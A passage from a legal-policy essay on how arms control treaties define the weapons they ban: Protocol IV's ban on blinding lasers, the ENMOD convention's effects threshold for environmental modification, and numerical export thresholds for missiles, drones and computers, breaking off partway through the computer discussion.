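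The US Army's chief lawyer set out the opposing case two years later in *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), which the ICRC has since republished for teaching. The existing rule forbade weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", a phrase with no agreed definition. The memorandum compared lasers with shells, mines and bullets, which also blind people and often kill them. It also argued that it would be contradictory to outlaw using a laser on a soldier walking ten metres from a tank when a rangefinder could lawfully blind soldiers riding on it. But the law of war often treats a side effect differently from an aim, as when civilians die near a bombed factory. The memorandum also cited Sweden's failed proposals as evidence that such lasers were legal, arguing that states would not need a new rule against something already unlawful.

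The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts examined whether armies were likely to acquire the weapons, what lasers do to the eye, how blindness compares with other war wounds, and what the law already required. The comparison with other wounds mattered because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. At the last meeting, which 37 officials from 22 countries attended, participants disagreed about the existing law, but the vast majority favoured a new protocol to the CCW.

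The chance to ban blinding lasers came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly to tighten its rules on mines. Sweden pressed successfully for a mandate that allowed new protocols. In August 1994 it proposed banning the use of laser beams against people where serious damage to eyesight was the intended or expected result. The ICRC's version prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. Both proposals restricted conduct, but several governments would not ban blinding without naming the weapon, and the January 1995 draft combined a rule on conduct with a ban on lasers "primarily designed to blind". By then 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate military lasers outweighed any humanitarian gain.

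Two products changed the debate that year. Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed the power to "injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant" among the laser's major applications. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on an M16 rifle and could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) lists five American laser weapons that had reached the prototype stage: the LCMS, Stingray, Outrider, Dazer and Cobra.

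| System | What it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Dazzle Sight | Fitted to British warships in the early 1980s | Discontinued |
| Stingray | American, for an armoured vehicle | Two went to the 1991 Gulf War, unused; later disassembled |
| Dazer | American, hand-held forerunner of the LCMS | Went to the Gulf War, unused |
| Saber 203 | American laser illuminator | Marines used it to scare off a crowd in Somalia in 1995 |
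| LCMS | American, rifle-mounted | Cancelled in October 1995 |
| Portable Laser Disturber | Chinese, portable | Apparently withdrawn from sale |

In July, 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS prototypes. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a ban. Jan Lodal, a senior policy official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that the Pentagon knew of "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

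The conference opened three weeks later, and Perry's phrase became the core of Article 1. Delegates found the rule on conduct harder to agree on. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that delegates should worry about victims, and proposed a ban on ordering anyone to blind people. China considered this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations recast the rule as the duty of precaution that Article 2 places on states. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, while the landmine talks, its main business, broke down. Protocol IV took effect on 30 July 1998, and the treaty record in vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* lists 109 parties.

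### Five devices

Norinco's device is a clear case of an anti-personnel blinding laser. The leaflet also advertised it for disabling sensors, so a ban on lasers with the "sole" function of blinding would have missed it, while "one of their combat functions" covers it. The evidence, however, came from the seller's own advertising. A company that learned from this would advertise the same device differently, and Doswald-Beck notes that trade articles of the early 1990s already tended to mention only the temporary effects of such lasers. Outsiders would then need test reports, specifications or legal reviews, like the 1994 Army review of the LCMS that Human Rights Watch obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. Freedom of information laws usually exempt military secrets, and Protocol IV has no inspectors. Austria proposed a promise to consult over compliance problems, but the conference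 ran out of time.

A dazzler is a low-power visible laser that overwhelms sight with glare. Its beam widens as it travels, so the light reaching the eye weakens with distance, and the same dazzler can be safe at 300 metres and harmful at 50. *Laser Dazzler Effects and Applications* (2023), a US Defense Department briefing from the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, gives the safety limit as 2.5 milliwatts per square centimetre for a quarter of a second. The hazard distance is the range at which the strongest part of the beam falls below that limit.

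Several dazzlers in American service emit 250 milliwatts. If such a beam starts with negligible width and widens by one metre per kilometre, it is 30 centimetres wide at 300 metres and delivers an average of about 0.35 milliwatts per square centimetre. At 50 metres it is 5 centimetres wide and delivers about 13 milliwatts per square centimetre, five times the exposure limit. The limit includes a safety margin, so this exposure would not always cause injury, but a longer exposure or a stronger laser might.

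The Office says that Protocol IV does not ban dazzlers, because their makers intend temporary effects, but that each new device may need its own review. This is a fair reading of Article 1. But as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that blinds temporarily at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so the lawfulness of the design depends on the range at which soldiers are expected to use it. A "dazzler" whose normal targets were 50 metres away would be hard to defend. Below the hazard distance, Article 2 is the rule that matters, and some devices reduce the danger by measuring the range to the target and widening the beam automatically.

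Article 1 does not cover laser rangefinders because they measure distance and are not weapons, although the eye can focus some wavelengths onto the retina at 100,000 times their original intensity. Accidental blinding falls under Article 3, and Article 2 gives states a reason to buy eye-safe models, as some had begun to do by 1996. The harder case is a soldier who deliberately points a rangefinder at someone's face, because the drafters dropped the general rule against doing so in Vienna. Doswald-Beck argues that Article 2 still rules out orders to blind, and a state that issued them would clearly not be taking precautions. If a soldier acts on his own, the text requires only that his army should have trained him not to do it.

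A laser aimed at an optical sight destroys a sensor and reaches nobody's eye if the sight is a camera that feeds a screen, but if the sight is a telescope or binoculars, the glass survives and concentrates the beam in the user's eye. VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons* concludes that this blinding appears to be acceptable under the protocol. Doswald-Beck disagrees, arguing that blinding someone through their binoculars is direct and deliberate and so cannot be "incidental or collateral" under Article 3.

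She is right about Article 3, but removing an exemption does not create a prohibition. Articles 1 and 2 protect only unenhanced vision, which someone using binoculars does not have. The stronger objection to a laser designed to blind people through optics is that a beam able to do so through a gunsight at a kilometre can also blind the naked eye at closer range. Its designers would therefore have to show that they never meant it for that.

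Opinio Juris' *Star Wars, Indeed* (2014) cited Protocol IV as a limit on the laser that the US Navy was sending to the Persian Gulf. High-energy lasers that shoot down drones are now in service. The Israeli military received Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts, in December 2025, according to Defense Magazine's *The Laser Revolution in Counter-UAS* (2026). Laser Wars' *The Global Laser Weapon Wave* cites a report that Israel has sent a version to the United Arab Emirates.

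William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, examined anti-drone lasers such as Iron Beam in the Lieber Institute's *The Drone Threat, the Laser Response, and the Law* (2025). He thinks it most unlikely that anyone would design them to blind people, so Article 1 of Protocol IV does not apply. Article 2 does apply, though he expects the beam will normally pass well above people's eyes. His main concern is aircraft. Iron Beam has reportedly hit targets up to 4.34 kilometres away, and he recommends that states test the beam's effects on anything beyond the target and warn or exclude civilian flights where necessary. These recommendations are based mainly on the general duties to review new weapons and protect civilians, rather than on Protocol IV. Iron Beam is some 400,000 times as powerful as a 250-milliwatt dazzler, but it is easier to clear under the design test because its makers built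 it to burn drones.

### "Primarily" in the landmine treaties

Britain wanted the word "primarily" in Protocol IV. It was left out there, but CCW states used it in the landmine rules they finished in May 1996, which define an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans these mines outright, repeats the definition without "primarily".

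The word "primarily" had a legitimate purpose, because armies often fit anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tries to lift the mine. Germany and a group of other states declared in 1996 that the word meant only that such a device did not turn an anti-tank mine into an anti-personnel one. But the wording also let a government keep a mine that a footstep would set off by arguing that its main purpose was something else. Britain's JP233, for example, was a dispenser that aircraft used to crater runways and scatter small mines around the holes to hinder repairs. Britain could have argued that those mines were chiefly for closing an airfield. It withdrew the system after joining the Ottawa Convention, under which a mine's main purpose no longer matters.

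The Ottawa drafters kept the exception for anti-handling devices but put it in a separate sentence. That sentence also leaves a gap, because some anti-vehicle mines have tripwires or other sensitive fuses that a person on foot can trigger. Britain and Germany have held that the convention does not cover mines built for vehicles, while the ICRC and many other parties say it covers any such mine that a person can set off by accident.

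The older CCW protocol on incendiary weapons shows the effect of keeping the word "primarily". It covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and excludes those whose incendiary effects are incidental. It therefore does not cover white phosphorus shells, which armies classify as smoke or signalling munitions. Human Rights Watch reports that Israel burst such shells over populated parts of southern Lebanon between 2023 and 2026. Similar wording in the laser protocol might have excluded the LCMS. The Army's 1994 review argued that even a ban on lasers designed solely to blind would not cover the LCMS, because its "primary effect" was on optics and its effect on people was "ancillary".

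### Two readings of the record

Doswald-Beck calls Protocol IV the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used on the battlefield. The evidence since 1995 mostly supports her. The Pentagon announced the cancellation of the LCMS on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol, and no army is known to have fielded a laser built to blind people since. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) treats the ban as customary law, which would bind states that never joined the protocol, and repeats the wording of Article 1, including its limits.

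Her historical claim needs two corrections. The 1899 gas declaration also came before the weapon. And lasers had probably blinded soldiers already, since American military intelligence judged it "highly probable" that they had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. A 1997 CIA paper put Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers at more than 4,000 and concluded that Iraq had used some systems to injure eyes. The protocol therefore stopped the spread of the weapon, which is still a considerable achievement.

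The sceptical reading is that governments gave up weapons they hardly wanted. The United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons of this type by 1995 without fully fielding one, and Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that their military value was very limited. It also thought that Perry's policy, which supplied the wording of Article 1, had been written to protect every existing American project. At a 2022 webinar hosted by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), Matheson said that the ban's narrow scope had helped to persuade reluctant states.

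The LCMS is the best evidence for choosing between these readings. The protocol's wording could be read to allow it, yet the Pentagon cancelled it six weeks after signing the contract. Arkin judged American policy more definitive than the treaty, and Doswald-Beck thought states were following the protocol's general aim rather than its wording. The Army had planned to buy about 2,500 of the systems for $275 million, but their military value was modest, so the case does not show that a ban this narrow would keep a state from building a weapon it thought decisive.

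Meanwhile, the lasers that the protocol permits have multiplied. The ICRC's *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) cites dazzlers and high-energy lasers, along with a changed medical understanding of blindness, as reasons for the parties to resume work on the protocol. In 1995 the parties agreed to keep the definition of permanent blindness under consideration, but the 20/200 figure has not changed. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who regards the protocol as a model for rules on autonomous weapons, told the 2022 webinar that fear of reopening the negotiations had made it hard to discuss the protocol in depth.

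## Definition by effect: environmental modification

A design test cannot be applied to a weapon that has no design yet. In the 1970s American and Soviet officials wanted to limit weapons that nobody knew how to build, such as artificial earthquakes and steered hurricanes, so they used an effects threshold, which defined the weapons by what they would do. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, known as ENMOD (for "environmental modification"), opened for signature on 18 May 1977 and took effect in October 1978. Its 78 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India.

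### The four conditions

A state breaks Article I only if four conditions hold. It must use an environmental modification technique. The use must be "military or any other hostile". The effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Those effects must be the means of "destruction, damage or injury" to another party.

Article II covers any technique for changing the "dynamics, composition or structure" of the Earth or of outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". The Earth includes its living things, rock, water and air. This definition is broad enough to include seeding one cloud or diverting one stream, so most of the limits have to come from Article I.

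The word "deliberate" helps narrow the definition. Bombs leave craters and army trucks emit exhaust, but the American delegate, Martin, told the negotiators in 1975 that the ban did not cover such incidental damage. The legal scholar Joanna Jarose (2024), in *A Sleeping Giant?*, adds that a state need only intend some change to the environment, so a state that meant to cause a shower but caused a flood would still be responsible for the flood.

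Article I of the Environmental Modification Convention bans only use. Research, development and stockpiling stay lawful, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention also bans developing weapons. Jarose reads Article I as requiring actual damage, so other states can judge a breach only after it has happened. The victim must be another party to the convention, so Article I does not cover damage to the high seas or to a government's own people. Most negotiators thought that protecting non-parties would remove their reason to join, although Britain and the Netherlands have since extended the promise to any state that observes Article I.

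### What the three adjectives mean

Several delegations asked what the adjectives in Article I meant. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the text, defined them in a set of Understandings, which it sent to the UN General Assembly with the draft in 1976. "Widespread" means an area "on the scale of several hundred square kilometres", "long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season, and "severe" means "serious or significant disruption or harm" to people, natural or economic resources, or other assets. Martin had first proposed a stricter definition of "severe", which required "very serious disruption" of the environment and "very serious damage or injury" to people or property.

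A further Understanding lists phenomena that a technique might cause: earthquakes, tsunamis, "an upset in the ecological balance of a region", and changes in weather, climate, ocean currents, the ozone layer or the ionosphere. The committee understood that hostile use producing any of these would cross the threshold. In practice the list works as a presumption, because a state that proves an enemy caused a tsunami as a weapon does not also have to measure the damage. The list is open-ended, so the parties have to apply the three adjectives to any phenomenon not on it.

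The list of examples was originally part of Article II, but the negotiators moved it out because some delegations feared that including it in the treaty would restrict the definition. Sweden complained that the list still made the threshold look higher than it was. West Germany wanted examples from the real world instead of science fiction. Both objections had merit, since many later commentators have treated the listed earthquakes and tsunamis as if they were the definition.

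### "Or" and "and"

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also concluded in 1977, uses almost the same three adjectives. Articles 35 and 55 forbid methods of warfare that a state intends, or should expect, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". The "and" means that damage must meet all three tests. According to the drafting record, "long-term" means a decade or more, and the ban excludes destruction on the scale of the French battlefields of the First World War. By their own terms, ENMOD's Understandings apply only to ENMOD.

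The table takes three imaginary attacks between states that have joined both treaties.

| Attack | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| An army seeds clouds and floods 400 square kilometres for a week | Covered, because the area is enough | Not covered, because the damage is too brief |
| An army strips 500 square kilometres of forest with herbicide, and regrowth takes thirty years | Covered | Covered if the damage is also severe |
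| An army shells a chemical depot, knowing that the leak will ruin a region for thirty years | Not covered, because the damage is a side effect | Covered if the damage is also severe |

ENMOD can set a low threshold because it covers only deliberate manipulation. Additional Protocol I has a higher one because it also covers the side effects of ordinary fighting, and armies would hardly have accepted a ban on every bombardment that damages a valley for a season. Lawyers are still working out how the higher threshold applies to new kinds of damage. The ICRC's *Beyond the blast radius* (2026) considers one such case, harm to the climate.

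The two sets of meanings are easy to confuse. In *How Much is Too Much?*, a report on a workshop that Canada held to prepare for an ENMOD review conference, the physicist Derek Paul (1992) gave "about a decade" as the accepted meaning of "long-lasting", which is roughly the other treaty's figure.

### Where the threshold came from

From 1966 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the rainy season on North Vietnamese supply routes. The aim was to soften roads, cause landslides and wash out river crossings, according to *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* (1974), which calls the results "limited and unquantifiable". The *New York Times* exposed the programme in July 1972. That month, the Federation of American Scientists records, the American government renounced the hostile use of climate modification, which nobody could yet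 carry out. Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* points out that the government took no stand against seeding clouds or dispersing fog, which it could already do. A year later the Senate voted 82 to 10 for a treaty that would ban all such weapons and research into them.

Guhin set out three options for the White House. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban every hostile use, including rainmaking. The Defense Secretary's office proposed to ban only techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", which would leave armies free to make rain or fog over a battlefield. On verification, it argued that other states would probably notice an attempt to alter an ocean but might miss a few seeding flights.

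In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1974), Kissinger recommended the threshold to President Ford, although he thought the military case for hostile rainmaking was weak. He warned that critics would accuse the United States of proposing to ban "everything except the things we know how to do and have done". Ford accepted the advice, and Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* made the threshold the American position.

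The Soviet Union had meanwhile taken its own draft to the United Nations. That draft banned developing the techniques as well as using them, and it listed simple methods such as burning vegetation and flooding land. American diplomats called it "troublesome and unacceptable". On 21 August 1975 the two governments submitted identical drafts, which were much closer to the American position and left out the simple methods.

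The Polish arms control writer Jozef Goldblat objected that techniques with smaller effects "have escaped proscription", and wanted an absolute ban. According to a note in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987), Argentina told the committee that it could not accept Article II or the paragraph containing the threshold. It joined eleven years later, declaring that it would interpret the adjectives as defined in the Understandings. Turkey complained that the adjectives were unclear, reserved the right to interpret them itself, and never ratified. The General Assembly approved the text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Mexico and Kuwait voted against it. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, states tried to clarify or delete the three adjectives during the negotiations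 and at the review conferences, but never reached consensus.

The Dutch delegate, van der Zee, gave the best defence of the threshold. He had looked for hostile uses that would remain lawful and found only minor ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border. He was largely right under the final wording, because an attack needs to meet only one of the three tests to be banned. But this does not answer Goldblat's objection of principle that banning hostile use above a threshold implies that hostile use below it is acceptable. A total ban would also have avoided the argument about where the threshold falls.

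The Indochina rainmaking shows that even the people who drew the threshold were unsure where it lay. Guhin's paper puts "continuous and extended precipitation modification" on the forbidden side, yet it also says that the threshold would permit what the United States had done in Southeast Asia for six years. That operation aimed to add to a rainy season over a large area, and under the Understandings it would probably count as a change in weather patterns. North Vietnam would still have had to show which rain the seeding had caused, and it had little chance of doing so if the United States could not measure the result itself.

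### Herbicides and the two review conferences

American forces sprayed herbicides over large areas of South Vietnam to remove forest cover. In March 1976 the British delegate asked whether the new convention would ban this, and Martin replied that it would if the effects were widespread, long-lasting or severe. He added that upsetting the ecological balance of a region would at least count as widespread. Spraying is an ordinary technology, so his answer later made it harder to argue that ENMOD covers only futuristic weapons.

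The parties first met to review the convention in September 1984. They declared by consensus that they had "faithfully observed" it and noted that nobody had needed the complaint procedure, according to vLex's *Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare*. Britain said the convention was about new techniques, while Czechoslovakia said it also covered existing ones. The declaration avoided the question by reaffirming Article II.

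At the second conference, in September 1992, the parties adopted Martin's answer. They declared that hostile use of herbicides is forbidden if it upsets a region's ecological balance and so causes effects above the threshold. This would rule out spraying on the scale of the Vietnam War but still allow clearing weeds around a base.

The states could not agree on whether other simple techniques fell under the same rule. The United Nations' *Compte rendu analytique provisoire de la 6ème séance* (1992) records the closing debate. Peggy Mason of Canada complained that some states called the convention a futuristic document about exotic technologies while accepting that it covered herbicides. Canada, Finland and the Netherlands thought that it covered every level of technology. Mason also pointed out that the 1984 declaration had said the provisions of Article I "remain" effective, while the new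 one said only that they "have been" effective and dropped a reference to the present state of technology. These changes slightly support her reading, but states that disagree often settle on wording that each can interpret in its own way.

Several parties planned to ask for a Consultative Committee of Experts, which the convention provides for, to clear up the uncertainty, but no committee has met. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference, and fewer than the required ten said yes, according to ICRC's *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026). The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have kept its definition current by meeting about every five years, whereas ENMOD's parties can also hold such conferences but have done so twice.

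### The Kuwaiti oil fires

In early 1991 retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and some burned until November. Iraq had signed ENMOD but not ratified it, so the convention did not bind it. Argentina nevertheless called the destruction a "clear-cut example" of what the convention forbids. The fires easily passed the threshold for duration, and the doubts were about whether they met the other conditions.

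Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, reports that most scholars do not consider burning a well an environmental modification technique. They hold that the altered environment itself must do the damage, and the Iraqis had only destroyed man-made installations. This view is hard to reconcile with the agreement on herbicides, which kill plants directly without turning a natural force against anyone.

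The stronger doubt is about intention. Experts at the Canadian workshop argued that it would be hard to prove that Iraq meant to harm the environment rather than to "impede or impoverish the victors", as Paul puts it. If the troops lit the wells to darken the sky over the advancing army, they deliberately changed the atmosphere, but if they did it to deny Kuwait its oil, the smoke was a side effect. The soot would be the same in both cases, but only the first would fall under ENMOD. A definition by effect therefore doesn't remove the need to prove purpose, because two of ENMOD's other conditions, "deliberate" and "hostile", still require it.

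### Rain and sunlight

Hostility is even harder to prove when a government says it is helping its farmers. *Why the atmosphere could become the next geopolitical battleground* (Razdan, 2026) reports growing concern in several countries about the use of weather modification in cross-border rivalries. Suppose a state seeds clouds over its own territory to fill its reservoirs, and a neighbour downwind loses a season's rain. ENMOD does not require the state to act on foreign soil, and the loss could meet all three tests. But Article III says that the convention shall not hinder peaceful uses, and filling a reservoir is one. The neighbour would have to prove that the purpose was hostile and that the rain would otherwise have fallen on its fields.

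Solar geoengineering raises the same difficulty on a far larger scale. It aims to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Vöneky argues convincingly that such schemes fall within Article II, so their lawfulness under ENMOD depends on whether their purpose is peaceful. ENMOD does not define a peaceful purpose or say who has to prove one. In her view, a state cannot simply assert a peaceful purpose, and a state whose programme has no plausible peaceful explanation should have to prove its innocence. This would bring ENMOD close to the general purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires a "justification", although Article III of ENMOD does not contain that word.

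Her test would catch few geoengineers, because a programme to cool a warming planet always has a plausible peaceful explanation. ENMOD would not forbid such a programme even if it weakened the monsoon over another continent, however great the damage. Under a further Understanding, the convention does not deal with whether a peaceful use is lawful under other rules. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, reports that private capital is moving into solar geoengineering and that Washington and Beijing have begun to treat atmospheric modification as a matter of national security. This shift could matter legally, because a government that defends its programme on security grounds will find it harder to call the purpose peaceful.

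Parties to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, addressed part of this gap in October 2013. Their amendment on marine geoengineering covers deliberate interventions that manipulate natural processes in the sea and could do harm, "especially where those effects may be widespread, long lasting or severe". The wording clearly draws on ENMOD, but the amendment uses it differently. It applies whether or not the purpose is hostile, and potential harm is enough, so a government can refuse a permit before anyone acts. The word "especially" also means that the three adjectives describe the worst cases rather than set a minimum. The amendment regulates only listed activities, and so far the only one listed is ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients such as iron to make plankton grow). Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and a decade later only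 a handful had done so.

### Dead letter or sleeping giant

Many lawyers think the ENMOD treaty has no practical value, and Emily Crawford has called it a "toothless tiger". Armies cannot cause earthquakes or tsunamis at will, no party has ever lodged a formal complaint, and the parties have not met since 1992. Jarose replies that this judgement rests partly on repetition, and traces one chain of citations from Goldblat's criticism in 1982 through three later authors, each relying on the one before.

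She concludes that ENMOD covers any method, however simple, that a state uses to change the environment deliberately for a hostile purpose, if the effects are large enough. Article II refers to "any technique" and does not mention advanced science. A Canadian working paper that delegates consulted in 1975 listed burning vegetation, starting landslides and diverting rivers. When Martin explained the definition, he distinguished intended from incidental damage but did not distinguish advanced from simple methods.

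Her examples go beyond earthquakes. She thinks Russia probably breached ENMOD if it deliberately destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam in June 2023 to cause a flood, since both states are parties and the flood passed the threshold for area and severity. Attacking a satellite to fill an orbit with debris could also qualify, as Brazil said at the United Nations in 2023. The artificial islands that China built on reefs in the South China Sea could qualify too, if they damaged the fisheries of Vietnam, another party.

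The herbicide agreement is her best evidence, because nobody has explained why spraying should be the only simple technique that ENMOD covers. The drafting history supports her less than she suggests. The superpowers removed burning and flooding from the Soviet list when they wrote their joint draft, and a defender of the narrow reading can say that they did so deliberately. The 1992 conference also split on this question, so she cannot claim that the parties agree with her. The dam is her strongest example, since a flood is a natural force turned against an enemy. The islands are her weakest, because China dredged the reefs to build bases and the damage to the fisheries looks like the incidental kind that Martin excluded.

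The absence of complaints under ENMOD is weaker evidence than the critics assume. A treaty against weapons that nobody has built will produce few complaints, and in 1984 the parties took their absence as a sign of compliance. The absence is harder to explain for simple methods, because Ukraine could have complained after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. But complaints go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, so Ukraine had little to gain from one, however Article II is interpreted.

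Some official descriptions of the convention have moved towards Jarose's reading. A 2003 ICRC fact sheet gave hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate as examples of what the convention bans. The ICRC's May 2026 edition adds an upset in the ecological balance of a region, which an army can cause with a crop-spraying plane.

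## Definition by number: missiles, computers, chips and quantum computers

ENMOD's negotiators defined "widespread" numerically, but nobody can measure the affected area until after the attack. Export controls instead apply numerical thresholds to the machine itself, before anyone sells it.

A numerical limit is short and keeps its meaning in translation, and a manufacturer can usually tell which side of it a product falls on without asking a lawyer. It is also easy to negotiate, because delegations that cannot agree on what "severe" means can still settle on 300 when one side wants 200 and the other 400.

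Numerical limits fail in two main ways. Ordinary technology can overtake them, so that a threshold meant for supercomputers ends up covering office computers. Builders can also design just under them. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, more than almost any cruiser then had. The major navies promptly built cruisers to those limits, and several secretly exceeded them.

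### Missiles: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The G7 governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty. Its 35 members restrict exports of unmanned systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. They place complete systems above that threshold in Category I and apply a "strong presumption of denial" to requests to buy them.

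The 500-kilogram figure is about the weight of a crude early nuclear warhead, and the 300-kilometre figure is roughly the shortest distance at which a missile would matter strategically in the most compact regions where a nuclear war might start. The threshold also covered the obvious target of the time, the Soviet Scud-B, which carried about a tonne for about 300 kilometres.

A missile flies farther with a lighter load, so members must calculate its range with a 500-kilogram payload, whatever payload the seller advertises. This prevents the easiest evasion, but sellers still build missiles close to the limit. Russia, a member, advertises the export version of its Iskander missile at 280 kilometres and 480 kilograms. The BrahMos cruise missile, a joint Russian and Indian project, had an advertised range of 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016. In March 2017 India tested one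 to about 450 kilometres, which suggests that the regime's limit, more than the engineering, had kept the range down.

The members later added a purpose test. According to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, the guidelines also include a presumption of denial for unmanned systems "of any capability" if the buyer intends them for weapons of mass destruction. This rule covers a light missile meant to carry nerve gas, even though it is well below the numerical limit.

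Drones posed a harder problem. The regime covers delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", and in 1987 a large unmanned aircraft was in practice a cruise missile or a gunnery target. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which entered service twenty years later, can carry well over a tonne and fly some 1,850 kilometres, so it falls in Category I. An F-16 fighter carries more and can deliver a nuclear bomb, but the regime does not cover it because it has a pilot.

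In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (New Paradigms Forum), Christopher Ford, who ran non-proliferation policy at the State Department in 2020, argued that many drones now met the definition without posing the nuclear threat it was meant to address. For those drones, he called the regime "gravely out of date". He is right about the Reaper, which is slow, easy to see on radar and a poor way to get a bomb past air defences. The main argument against an exception is that any other member could use the same reasoning for a system it wanted to sell.

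The United States proposed changing the rule in 2018, but the regime works by consensus and the other members did not agree. On 24 July 2020 the United States acted alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, the new policy treats "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones that cannot exceed 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, where the presumption of denial does not apply. This made the Reaper and the larger Global Hawk easier to export, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The Biden administration kept the policy.

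On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that this opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s. The motive was partly commercial. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an American official who wanted the United States to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

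The members did not change the 300 and 500 figures in 2020 or 2025. The 2020 policy at least added a speed limit of 800 kilometres per hour, which had some logic because most cruise missiles fly faster than that. The 2025 policy sets no numerical limit, so another government cannot tell in advance which drones Washington will sell.

### Computers: MTOPS and its replacement

Fast computers help states design nuclear weapons and break codes. From the early 1990s the United States measured them for export purposes by Composite Theoretical Performance, which officials calculated from a machine's specifications, without running it, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the rules sorted countries into tiers. Exporters could sell computers to Tier 3 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, without a licence up to a performance limit that depended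 on whether the buyer was civilian or military.

| Date | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in Tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from early 2000 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| By December 2003 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

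Between 1996 and 2001 the civilian limit doubled about every seventeen months, roughly as fast as computers were improving. Officials were choosing the highest speed that foreigners could not easily buy elsewhere. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) attributed the March 2000 increase to "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". That October's notice, in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), justified 28,000 as "a realistic and enforceable control level" because such machines were widely available commercially.

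They had little else to base the limit on. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found in 1998 that the executive branch had not identified the performance levels at which countries of concern might use these computers for defence. Without that link to harm, a limit was bound to look arbitrary once shops sold machines above it. In 1999 Apple used this in a television advertisement that presented its Power Mac G4 as the first personal computer the government had classed as a weapon.

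By then a buyer did not need a supercomputer. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high performance computer, and nobody could stop a foreign laboratory from building such a cluster.

The United States and the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export lists, replaced MTOPS in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, explained why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). MTOPS rated cheap clusters of mass-market processors as equal to specially built vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and suit weapons simulation much better. It also counted calculations on short numbers,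 which home computers could by then do quickly for video and sound, and this overstated their scientific power by as much as a factor of two.

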